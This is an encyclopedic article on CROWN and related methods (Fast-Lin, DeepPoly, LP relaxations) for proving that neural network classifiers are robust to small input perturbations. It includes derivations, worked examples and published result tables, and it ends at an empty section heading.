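# CROWN: certifying neural network robustness with linear bounds

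## The certification problem and Fast-Lin, 2017 to mid-2018

CROWN is an algorithm for proving that a neural network gives the same answer on every input within a set distance of a starting point. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Largely the same group had produced its predecessor, Fast-Lin, that same year. Both respond to a weakness in image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. A carefully chosen change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier put it in the wrong class. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

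Many defences followed, but attackers broke most of them. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reports that many of the defences submitted to one leading machine-learning conference were broken before the review period ended. Because a defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one, certification aims for a guarantee that no later attack can overturn.

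### Distortion, radius and margin

The attacker in this literature knows the network completely and may move an input $x_0$ to any point of the $\ell_p$ ball

$$B_p(x_0,\epsilon)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ determines how distance is measured. Under $\ell_\infty$, each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the images, and under $\ell_1$, to the sum of the absolute changes. The ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. A slightly rotated photograph can lie far outside it, so a certificate for the ball does not guarantee robustness to rotation.

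A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class $c$ minus the score of another class $j$, or $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. The prediction remains $c$ as long as every margin is positive. The minimum adversarial distortion $r_0$ is the size of the smallest input change, measured in the chosen norm, that alters the prediction.

Attacks can bound $r_0$ from above, and proofs can bound it from below. A successful attack at distance 0.13 shows that $r_0$ is at most 0.13, but a failed attack gives no bound on $r_0$, since a better one might succeed. A proof that all margins remain positive throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ shows that $r_0$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is then called a certified radius. A failed proof also gives no bound, because the network may be robust and the proof method too weak to show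 it.

What makes the proof hard is the structure of the network. Layer $k$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each entry:

$$y^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\qquad h^{(k)}=\sigma\!\left(y^{(k)}\right),\qquad h^{(0)}=x.$$

The last layer skips the activation and outputs the scores. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which returns $\max(y,0)$. Suppose we have proved that the number entering a neuron's ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, called its pre-activation bounds, for every input in the ball. If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on and passes its input through unchanged. If $u\le 0$, it is always off and outputs zero. If $l<0<u$, it is unstable, and may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

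If no neurons are unstable, the network is a single linear function on the ball, and a one-line formula gives the worst margin. Each unstable neuron can double the number of linear pieces, so $n$ of them can produce up to $2^n$ pieces, one for each on-off pattern.

### The options in early 2018

Exact solvers search through those patterns. The best known was Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, so that a ReLU constraint can be violated temporarily and repaired later. Only when repair fails does the solver split on a neuron, assuming that it is on or off and backtracking if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict"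 when the other aircraft is far enough away. But they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A single query on a network with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs can take a few hours, according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who presented Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Image classifiers are much larger, with hundreds of inputs and often thousands of neurons.

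Products of operator norms are at the other extreme. The operator norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases distances, so the product over all layers limits how fast the scores can change. Dividing the margin at $x_0$ by such a limit gives a certified radius with very little computation. However, this method assumes that every layer stretches by its maximum at once. On a three-layer network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Weng and colleagues obtained an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.00007 this way, against 0.022 from Fast-Lin. On their four-layer MNIST network, under $\ell_2$ and with the least likely class as the attacker's target, the method did better than Fast-Lin, with a radius of 0.237 against 0.207.

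Interval bound propagation (IBP) also requires very little computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer by interval arithmetic, but doesn't account for how neurons depend on one another. For example, if an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and two neurons compute $x+1$ and $x+2$, both are always on, and the second minus the first is always 1. IBP keeps only their separate ranges, $[0,2]$ and $[1,3]$, so its bound on the difference is $[-1,3]$. This slack accumulates over many layers.

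Wong and Kolter took a middle course. For an unstable neuron with input $y$ and output $h$, they replaced the bent ReLU graph by the smallest convex region containing it, a triangle:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge y,\qquad h\le \frac{u(y-l)}{u-l}.$$

Every constraint is now linear, so minimising the margin is a linear program (LP), which existing solvers handle reliably. The triangle allows some combinations of values that the real network cannot produce, so the LP minimum can be lower than the true minimum but never higher. A positive LP minimum is therefore a valid certificate.

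Solving one LP per image and per rival class was still too slow. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, a companion maximisation in which any permitted solution, optimal or not, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes such a solution. The pass leaves one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which they set to $u/(u-l)$ rather than optimising it. The method was fast enough for training, and they used it to produce an MNIST classifier with a proven error of at most 5.8 per cent against any $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.1.

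### How Fast-Lin works

Fast-Lin reaches the same layer-by-layer bounds without any mention of linear programs. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y\;\le\;\max(y,0)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)\qquad\text{for } l\le y\le u.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph on $[l,u]$. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. For $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the slope is 3/4 and the vertical gap between the lines is also 3/4. The strip between them contains Wong and Kolter's triangle, so for the same $l$ and $u$, a full LP over the triangle gives bounds at least as tight.

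The computation proceeds one layer at a time. In the first layer the pre-activations are linear in the input, and their bounds are exact. Neuron $r$, with weight row $W_r$ and bias $b_r$, has

$$l_r,\,u_r=W_r x_0+b_r\mp\epsilon\|W_r\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The last term is the most that a change of size $\epsilon$ can add or subtract. These numbers determine each neuron's state. A neuron's slope $d_r$ is 1 if it is always on, 0 if it is always off, and $u_r/(u_r-l_r)$ if it is unstable.

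A neuron in the second layer takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. To bound that sum from below, Fast-Lin uses the lower line wherever the weight is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative, since a negative weight turns an overestimate into an underestimate. With weights $w_r$ and bias $b$, the result is

$$\sum_r w_r d_r\,(W_r x+b_r)\;-\sum_{\substack{r\ \text{unstable}\\ w_r<0}} w_r d_r l_r\;+\;b.$$

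This is one linear function of the input $x$, and the same norm formula as before gives its minimum over the ball. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives an upper bound. These bounds are the second layer's $l$ and $u$, which determine the slopes for the third layer, and so on to the output.

The equal slopes are what make this cheap. Swapping the upper line for the lower one changes only the constant terms, because the coefficient of $x$ is $w_r d_r$ either way. One matrix therefore serves for the upper and lower bounds of every neuron in a layer. Going backwards from the layer in question, the algorithm builds it as

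$$A^{(k-1)}=A^{(k)}W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)},$$

where $D^{(k-1)}$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes. It can save the products for one layer and reuse them for the next. If the two lines had different slopes, the right entry of $D$ would depend on the sign of each weight, and the upper and lower bounds would need separate matrices.

To turn these bounds into a certified radius, Fast-Lin first replaces the last layer's weights with the difference between the rows for classes $c$ and $j$, so that it bounds the margin directly instead of bounding two scores and subtracting. It then runs a binary search on $\epsilon$, recomputing everything at each trial value because the states and slopes change with the size of the ball.

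A network small enough to check by hand has one input and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$. Let $x$ run from −2 to 1, so that the true minimum is −2. Both neurons are unstable. The first has $l=-2$, $u=1$ and slope 1/3, the second $l=-1$, $u=2$ and slope 2/3. Taking the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, Fast-Lin arrives at

$$\tfrac13x-\tfrac23(-x+1)=x-\tfrac23,$$

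whose minimum is about −2.67. The bound is valid but loose. (IBP happens to find the exact −2 here, so linear bounds do not win on every network.)

### Results

Weng and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks and averaged the results over 100 test images. The table gives their $\ell_\infty$ figures for MNIST, where the attacker's target is a randomly chosen class. The LP column comes from solving one linear program at the output, using Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layers.

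| Network | Fast-Lin | LP | Exact (Reluplex) | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0241 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | infeasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | infeasible | 0.1484 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | infeasible | infeasible | 0.1303 |

On the two toy networks, the exact distortion is two to three times the certified radius, except in one setting, with the least likely class as target, where it is 3.4 times. Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lin is more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The speedup is much larger on the deeper network, where Reluplex took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours per image and Fast-Lin took about six milliseconds.

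Fast-Lin's bounds are usually around 10 per cent looser than those from LP methods, and at worst about 35 per cent looser. Fast-Lin and its companion algorithm Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the margin can change, run 33 to 14,000 times faster than LP methods. Fast-Lip sometimes gives better bounds than the LP under $\ell_1$. Fast-Lin also handled a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in about 11 seconds per image on one processor core.

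In the last row of the table, with four wide layers, the best attack's distortion is about 16 times the certified radius, compared with about four times for two layers. The true minimum distortion lies somewhere between the certified radius and the attack's distortion. On the toy networks, where Reluplex computes it exactly, the attacks come within about 20 per cent of it and the certificates do not, so most of the gap on larger networks is probably slack in the bounds. This is to be expected, because loose bounds in one layer widen the strips in the next.

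Even loose certificates can help compare defences. On the three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, adversarial training (training on attacked images) raised the average certified radius from 0.022 to 0.173. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that attackers had already broken, raised it only to 0.038.

### What no fast algorithm can promise

The factor of two to three was observed on a few small trained networks. Weng and colleagues also proved a limit on the approximation factor that a fast algorithm can guarantee for the $\ell_1$ norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion of every ReLU network with $n$ neurons to within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, and P = NP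 would mean that every NP-complete problem has such an algorithm, which few researchers believe.

The proof encodes the set-cover problem as a network. The problem is to pick the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element in a list. Weng and colleagues gave the network one input for each set and one hidden unit for each element, and chose the weights so that the output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The smallest $\ell_1$ change to an all-zero input that flips the answer is then, up to a small correction, the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that approximating set cover within this factor is NP-hard. The theorem concerns networks built to be difficult and does not establish how well a fast method does on trained ones.

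A companion corollary went beyond polynomial time, stating that for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm achieves the same approximation in time $2^{o(n^c)}$. Weng and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula, needs time $2^{\delta n}$ for some $\delta>0$ when the formula has $n$ variables. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, when OpenAI published a faster algorithm with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) later gave a second refutation.

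The corollary has lost its premise, but the theorem is unaffected because it needs only P ≠ NP. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out that statements derived from the hypothesis do not become false with it. He also noted that OpenAI's new algorithm is nowhere near solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require. A weaker assumption, that 3-SAT needs time $2^{n^\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$, should still support a corollary of the same form. Practical verifiers gain nothing from the new algorithm. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

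### Two limits of Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin applies only to ReLU, because its three neuron states and its pair of bounding lines depend on a graph made of two straight pieces. It therefore doesn't cover smooth S-shaped activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, which are common in recurrent networks and elsewhere.

Fast-Lin also uses the same slope for both lines. The upper line is the best available, but any line $ay$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU, and $u/(u-l)$ is often a poor choice of $a$. In the hand-checked network above, using the flat line $a=0$ as the first neuron's lower line changes the network's lower bound to $-\tfrac23(1-x)$. Its minimum on the interval is −2, the true value. CROWN lets the two slopes differ, so the upper and lower bounds no longer share a single matrix.

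## How CROWN bounds a network, 2018

CROWN extends Fast-Lin to any activation function that two straight lines can enclose, whether or not the lines are parallel. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any choice of enclosing lines, each output of the network lies between two linear functions of the input throughout the ball. Their proof constructs these two functions step by step, so it also gives the algorithm for computing them.

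### From the output back to the input

Suppose that every hidden neuron $r$ already has pre-activation bounds $l_r$ and $u_r$, and two lines that hold between them:

$$\underline{s}_r\,y+\underline{t}_r\;\le\;\sigma(y)\;\le\;\overline{s}_r\,y+\overline{t}_r\qquad\text{for } l_r\le y\le u_r.$$

The quantity to bound is the margin between the correct class $c$ and a rival $j$. It is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs:

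$$f_c(x)-f_j(x)=\sum_r w_r\,\sigma(y_r)+b.$$

Here $w$ is the output layer's weight row for $c$ minus its row for $j$, and $b$ is the difference between the two biases. As in Fast-Lin, a lower bound takes the lower line wherever $w_r$ is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative:

$$\sum_r w_r\,\sigma(y_r)+b\;\ge\;\sum_r v_r\,y_r+t,\qquad v_r=\begin{cases}w_r\,\underline{s}_r & \text{if } w_r\ge 0,\\ w_r\,\overline{s}_r & \text{if } w_r<0,\end{cases}$$

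where $t$ collects $b$ and the weighted intercepts of the lines.

The bound no longer contains the last layer of activation functions. The numbers $y_r$ are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, $y=Wh+b'$, so the bound becomes $(vW)h+vb'+t$. This has the same form as at the start of the calculation, a row of coefficients times a layer of activations, plus a constant. Choosing lines by sign and multiplying by the previous weights therefore removes the next layer too, and the process repeats until only the input remains. The lines are chosen by the signs of the combined row $vW$, not the signs of the network's own weights. A neuron that feeds the next layer through a positive weight can still lower the margin if the neuron it feeds lowers it.

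At the end there is one row $A$ and one constant $t$ such that the margin is at least $Ax+t$ for every $x$ in the ball. Fast-Lin's norm formula gives the lowest value of that function:

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}(Ax+t)=Ax_0-\epsilon\|A\|_q+t,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Under $\ell_\infty$, $q$ is 1. The worst change moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the linear function by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Under $\ell_1$, $q$ is infinite, and the worst change moves only the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient, by the full $\epsilon$.

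An upper bound comes from swapping the two lines at every step, and it generally has a different row $A$.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as greedy. It assumes the worst case for each neuron separately, even where no single input could produce all those worst cases at once. The slack in the bounds comes from this assumption and from the gap between the activation function's curve and the lines that bound it.

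### A separate pass for every layer

Like Fast-Lin, CROWN needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden layer before it can bound the margin, and it computes them one layer at a time. From the second layer on, it treats each neuron as the output of a smaller network and runs the backward pass from there, once for the lower bound and once for the upper.

With $n$ neurons in every layer, a pass from layer $k$ multiplies about $k$ pairs of $n\times n$ matrices, which takes time proportional to $kn^3$. Adding this up over $m$ layers gives the $O(m^2n^3)$ total that Zhang and colleagues state. Doubling the depth multiplies the time by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

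CROWN can't reuse matrix products from one layer to the next as Fast-Lin does, because its choice of bounding line depends on the sign of a combined coefficient, which can differ between target neurons. Even with the extra work, CROWN took at most about twice as long as Fast-Lin on large ReLU networks in the experiments.

The backward pass can stop at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the input, and treat that layer's numerical bounds as an input region. Salman and colleagues point out that stopping after one layer gives IBP, so interval arithmetic is the fastest and loosest method in this family. Stopping partway takes less time than a full pass but gives looser bounds.

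### From a margin to a certified radius

In their main text, Zhang and colleagues bound the two scores separately and certify the image if the lower bound on $f_c$ exceeds the upper bound on $f_j$. A footnote gives the better version, used in Fast-Lin and in the derivation above, which subtracts the two scores' weight rows first and then bounds the margin. A hidden neuron that raises both scores equally has no effect on the margin, and the subtraction cancels it. Bounding the scores separately uses that neuron's lower line for $f_c$ and its upper line for $f_j$, so the gap between the lines makes the image harder to certify.

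As in Fast-Lin, a binary search on $\epsilon$ then finds a certified radius for each rival class, and the smallest of these holds against all classes. Each successful trial is a proof of robustness at that radius, so the radius the search returns is valid, though the method may be able to certify a larger one.

### Choosing the lines

For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line and changes only the lower slope $a$. The area between the lower line $ay$ and the ReLU is

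$$\tfrac12\left(a\,l^2+(1-a)\,u^2\right).$$

The first term is the area of the triangle to the left of zero, where the line runs below the flat part of the ReLU, and the second is the area of the triangle to the right. Because the expression is linear in $a$, its minimum is at one end of the range of $a$, so CROWN sets $a=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and $a=0$ otherwise. On $[-1.5,\,3.5]$, the total area is 1.125 with slope 1, 2.625 with Fast-Lin's slope of 0.7, and 6.125 with slope 0.

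The sigmoid, tanh and arctan all curve upwards (convex) below zero and downwards (concave) above it, so the same rules work for all three. The rules use tangents and chords, which join the two ends of the graph on $[l,u]$. A concave curve lies above its chords and below its tangents, and the reverse is true for a convex curve.

| Pre-activation bounds | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| $l\ge 0$ | tangent at any point of $[l,u]$ | chord |
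| $u\le 0$ | chord | tangent at any point of $[l,u]$ |
| $l<0<u$ | line through the left end that touches the curve at some $d\ge 0$ | line through the right end that touches the curve at some $d\le 0$ |

In the last row, if the touching point falls outside $[l,u]$, the chord takes the tangent's place.

Take tanh on $[-1,2]$. The upper line starts at the left end, where tanh is about −0.76, and has to touch the curve further right, so its slope must equal the slope of tanh at the touching point:

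$$\frac{\tanh d-\tanh(-1)}{d+1}=1-\tanh^2 d.$$

This equation has no closed-form solution for $d$, but a binary search gives $d\approx 0.46$ and a slope of about 0.82. The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at about −0.77, with a slope of about 0.58.

The equation for the upper line doesn't contain $u$, so the line is the same for any right end beyond 0.46, and it keeps rising after tanh has levelled off. At $y=2$ the line has reached 1.69, while tanh is 0.96 and never exceeds 1. Wide pre-activation bounds therefore make the linear bounds on S-shaped functions considerably looser. Other lines are possible. Zhang and colleagues say the same approach extends to leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus.

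### A network with two inputs

A small example shows both what the free lower slope gains and where the least-area rule fails. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let two ReLU neurons receive

$$y_1=2x_1+0.5x_2+1,\qquad y_2=-2x_1+0.5x_2+1.$$

Both range over $[-1.5,\,3.5]$. Both therefore have the upper line $0.7y+1.05$ and, since 3.5 is larger than 1.5, the lower line $y$.

Let the output be the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$. Both coefficients are positive, so a lower bound uses both lower lines:

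$$y_1+y_2=x_2+2\;\ge\;1.$$

This is the true minimum, which the network reaches at $x_1=0$, $x_2=-1$, where each ReLU outputs 0.5. Fast-Lin's lower lines have slope 0.7 and give $0.7(x_2+2)\ge 0.7$. IBP adds the two smallest possible outputs and gets 0.

Now let the output be the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$. The second coefficient is negative, so $y_2$ takes its upper line, and CROWN obtains

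$$y_1-(0.7y_2+1.05)=3.4x_1+0.15x_2-0.75\;\ge\;-4.3.$$

Fast-Lin obtains

$$0.7y_1-(0.7y_2+1.05)=2.8x_1-1.05\;\ge\;-3.85,$$

which is better. A lower slope of 0 for $y_1$ is better still:

$$0-(0.7y_2+1.05)=1.4x_1-0.35x_2-1.75\;\ge\;-3.5.$$

That is the true minimum, and IBP finds it too, as the smallest value of one ReLU minus the largest value of the other.

| Lower bound from | Sum | Difference |
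|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | −3.5 |
| Fast-Lin (slope 0.7) | 0.7 | −3.85 |
| CROWN (slope 1) | 1 | −4.3 |
| Lower slope 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| True minimum | 1 | −3.5 |

This happens because the two outputs have their minima in different places. The sum is smallest where both neurons are on, and the line $y$ equals the ReLU there. The difference is smallest at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$, where $y_1$ is −0.5 and its neuron is off. The flat line is exact at that point, while the line $y$ is too low by 0.5. The line $y$ leaves less area between itself and the ReLU because it is exact over the longer side of the interval, but the difference has its minimum over the shorter side.

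So minimising the area at each neuron does not guarantee the best final bound. No formula based only on $l$ and $u$ can fix this, because the two outputs share the same hidden neurons, with the same $l$ and $u$, but the best slope is 1 for the sum and 0 for the difference. Because the best slope depends on the output, α-CROWN later optimised the slopes instead of fixing them by rule.

Zhang and colleagues also allow a parabola in place of a line. Substituting it once gives a quadratic function of the previous layer's outputs. In a two-layer network those outputs are the inputs, so the function can be minimised directly over the ball. In a deeper network, it is minimised within the numerical bounds on that layer's outputs. An arbitrary quadratic may have many local minima, which would make a guaranteed bound hard to compute. The method therefore uses upward-curving parabolas under the neurons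 with positive coefficients and keeps straight upper lines for the rest. This makes the problem convex, and projected gradient descent (small downhill steps, each followed by a return to the ball) usually converges within a few iterations. In the example above, the parabola $y(y+1.5)/5$ meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and at the bend. It improves the bound on the difference to −3.6 but lowers the bound on the sum to 0.4.

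### DeepPoly

A group at ETH Zurich reached nearly the same method through abstract interpretation, a technique that checks a program by running it on whole sets of values at once and keeping, for each variable, a set that contains every value it can take. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented their verifier, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* at POPL, a programming languages conference. DeepPoly treats the network as the program. For each neuron, it stores numerical lower and upper bounds and two linear expressions in terms of earlier neurons, one bounding the neuron's value from below and the other from above. It tightens the numerical bounds by substituting the expressions backwards to the input, exactly as CROWN does.

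Singh and colleagues also explain why they keep only one lower line per neuron. The triangle around an unstable ReLU has two lower edges, 0 and $y$. If they kept both, each positive coefficient in a sum would double the number of candidate bounds, so a sum with $p$ positive coefficients would have $2^p$. DeepPoly keeps the edge that leaves the smaller area. CROWN follows the same rule, but when $u=|l|$ the areas are equal, and CROWN takes slope 1 while DeepPoly takes slope 0.

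When a neuron's lower and upper bounds are equally far from zero, choosing slope 0 or 1 for the ReLU's lower bound can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the DeepPoly paper's example, two inputs range over $[-1,1]$, and the first layer computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, so both neurons have bounds $[-2,2]$. A second-layer neuron adds their ReLUs, and the margin is that neuron's ReLU plus 1. With slope 0, the sum is at least 0 and the margin at least 1, which proves the classification. With slope 1, the lower bound on the sum is $2x_1$, or −2 at worst. The second-layer neuron is then unstable on $[-2,3]$ and also receives slope 1, so the margin bound falls to −1, which is too low to prove the classification. The proof also depends on subtracting the two scores before bounding them, because bounding them separately gives a margin of only −1 even with slope 0.

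Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly use the same relaxations and give numerically identical bounds. This is true for ReLU, except in ties, but the published rules for tanh and the sigmoid differ when $l<0<u$. In that case, DeepPoly gives both lines the curve's slope at whichever endpoint is flatter. For tanh on $[-1,2]$, this slope is about 0.07, and the area between the lines is about four times CROWN's.

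DeepPoly's experiments also compare the least-area rule with parallel lines on real networks. The parallel lines are those of DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the same group that matches Fast-Lin's precision on fully connected ReLU networks. On a digit classifier with nine hidden layers and no special training, with $\epsilon=0.01$ under $\ell_\infty$, DeepPoly proved 69 per cent of the test images robust and DeepZ 46 per cent. On a small convolutional network from DiffAI, a method that trains networks to be easy to certify, DeepZ did slightly better for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.10, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70 per cent and DeepZ 53. The least-area rule is a good default, but parallel lines sometimes beat it on real networks as well as in contrived examples.

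DeepPoly has two features that CROWN lacks. CROWN's theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a margin bound just above zero could be a rounding error. DeepPoly rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its certificates remain valid under floating-point arithmetic. DeepPoly can also certify rotations. Singh and colleagues used it to prove that a network recognises one image of a 3 at any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even when each pixel also changes by up to 0.001. The proof failed with a single box around all the rotated images, because the box also contained many images that were not rotations of the digit. They therefore split the range into 220 half-degree slices and ran DeepPoly on a separate box for each, which took about eight minutes in total.

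### How new was it?

The three reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted CROWN, disagreed about its novelty. One found the paper by Zhang and colleagues interesting and well written but thought the results might be too incremental, because they generalised methods such as Fast-Lin. Another praised its originality, particularly its treatment of general activation functions. The first reviewer had a point, since CROWN's backward pass is Fast-Lin's with one more choice at each neuron. But that choice enlarged the certified radius by up to 28 per cent on the ReLU networks in the paper. The worked example shows that making the choice by a fixed rule still misses some of the possible gain.

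## CROWN compared with interval, linear-programming and semidefinite methods

The 28 per cent gain over Fast-Lin is the largest Zhang and colleagues measured in their 2018 experiments. They reused Weng and colleagues' fully connected ReLU networks, with the same 100 test images and random target classes, and ran each method on one processor thread. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ radii and the time per image.

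| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Best attack | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 0.18 s | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.130 | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0235 | 19.6 s | 36.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

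CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin is about 9 per cent on two-layer networks, 21 per cent on four-layer networks and 26 per cent on seven-layer networks. It is 28 per cent on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network when the target is the least likely class. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin. This is true for the CIFAR-10 networks, but CROWN took 2.3 times as long on the four-layer MNIST network.

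These gains are small compared with the gap between the certified radii and the distortions the attacks needed. On the seven-layer network, with the runner-up class as target, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00148, while the best attack needed 0.0102, about seven times as much. With random targets, the ratio is about 13. If pixel brightness spans a range of 1, a radius of 0.00169 is less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image.

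CROWN did not always certify the largest radius. On the two-layer MNIST network under $\ell_1$, Fast-Lip certified an average radius of 5.10, compared with 4.18 for CROWN. On the four-layer network under $\ell_2$, the product of operator norms had beaten Fast-Lin for the least likely class, and CROWN beat the operator-norm bound only narrowly, by 0.251 to 0.237.

For tanh, sigmoid and arctan, CROWN took about 20 per cent longer than for ReLU and found nonzero radii on every network tested. Zhang and colleagues left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate. The reported radii do not show which activation is easiest to certify. The main text gives average $\ell_2$ radii of 0.27 for tanh, 0.44 for sigmoid and 0.30 for arctan on a three-layer MNIST network, but the appendix gives the same values for a four-layer one. The ReLU radius is 0.51 on three layers and 0.23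 on four, so ReLU has either the largest or the smallest radius of the four, depending on which label is right.

### The linear-programming barrier

Some of the gap to the attacks comes from CROWN's use of a single lower line where Wong and Kolter's linear program has a full triangle. Any point in the triangle satisfies $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge y$. Multiplying the first inequality by $1-a$ and the second by $a$, then adding them, gives $h\ge ay$, which is CROWN's lower line. Every point that the LP allows therefore also satisfies CROWN's inequalities, and each step of the backward substitution holds there too. It follows that

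$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}(Ax+t)\;\le\;\text{LP minimum}\;\le\;\text{true minimum of the margin},$$

provided that CROWN and the LP use the same pre-activation bounds. In the two-input example, the LP finds both true minima, because it can use whichever lower edge each output needs.

CROWN can also be seen as a quick way to find a feasible solution to the dual problem. Salman and colleagues showed that Wong and Kolter's backward pass becomes CROWN when the least-area rule sets the free parameter at each unstable neuron. They also proved that the dual Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018 has the same optimal value as the layer-by-layer relaxation, even though it keeps the true activation functions instead of relaxing them. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh, with the smallest convex region around the curve replacing the triangle.

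The LP minimum is thus the highest lower bound that a family of methods can reach, and Salman and colleagues measured it. Working layer by layer, they solved one LP for $l$ and another for $u$ at every hidden neuron, and then one for each margin. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

They compared the results with an attack, an exact search limited to one hour, and Wong and Kolter's greedy method, which uses Fast-Lin's slopes rather than CROWN's adaptive rule. The table gives robust error, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within $\epsilon$. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a certification method gives an upper bound. All four rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

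| Training | ε | Attack | Exact search | Full LP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network, solving the LPs exactly lowered the greedy error bound by about 10 percentage points, to 61.59 per cent. The exact search proved that the true error is at most 34.37 per cent, so the LP bound was still at least 27 points too high. CROWN was not in this comparison, but its bound could not have been below 61.59 per cent. Better slopes can therefore close less than half of the gap between the greedy bound and the true error.

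In the third row, by contrast, the greedy method comes within four points of the exact answer on a network that Wong and Kolter trained to make their bound tight. How loose a relaxation is depends heavily on the network.

Salman and colleagues also searched for certified radii, though on only ten images per dataset because the search took so much computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius certified by the full LP. They attribute this gap to treating neurons in the same layer as independent, to errors that build up from layer to layer, and to the relaxation of each unstable neuron. Semidefinite methods address the first cause, and branch and bound addresses the third by splitting unstable neurons.

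### What semidefinite methods add

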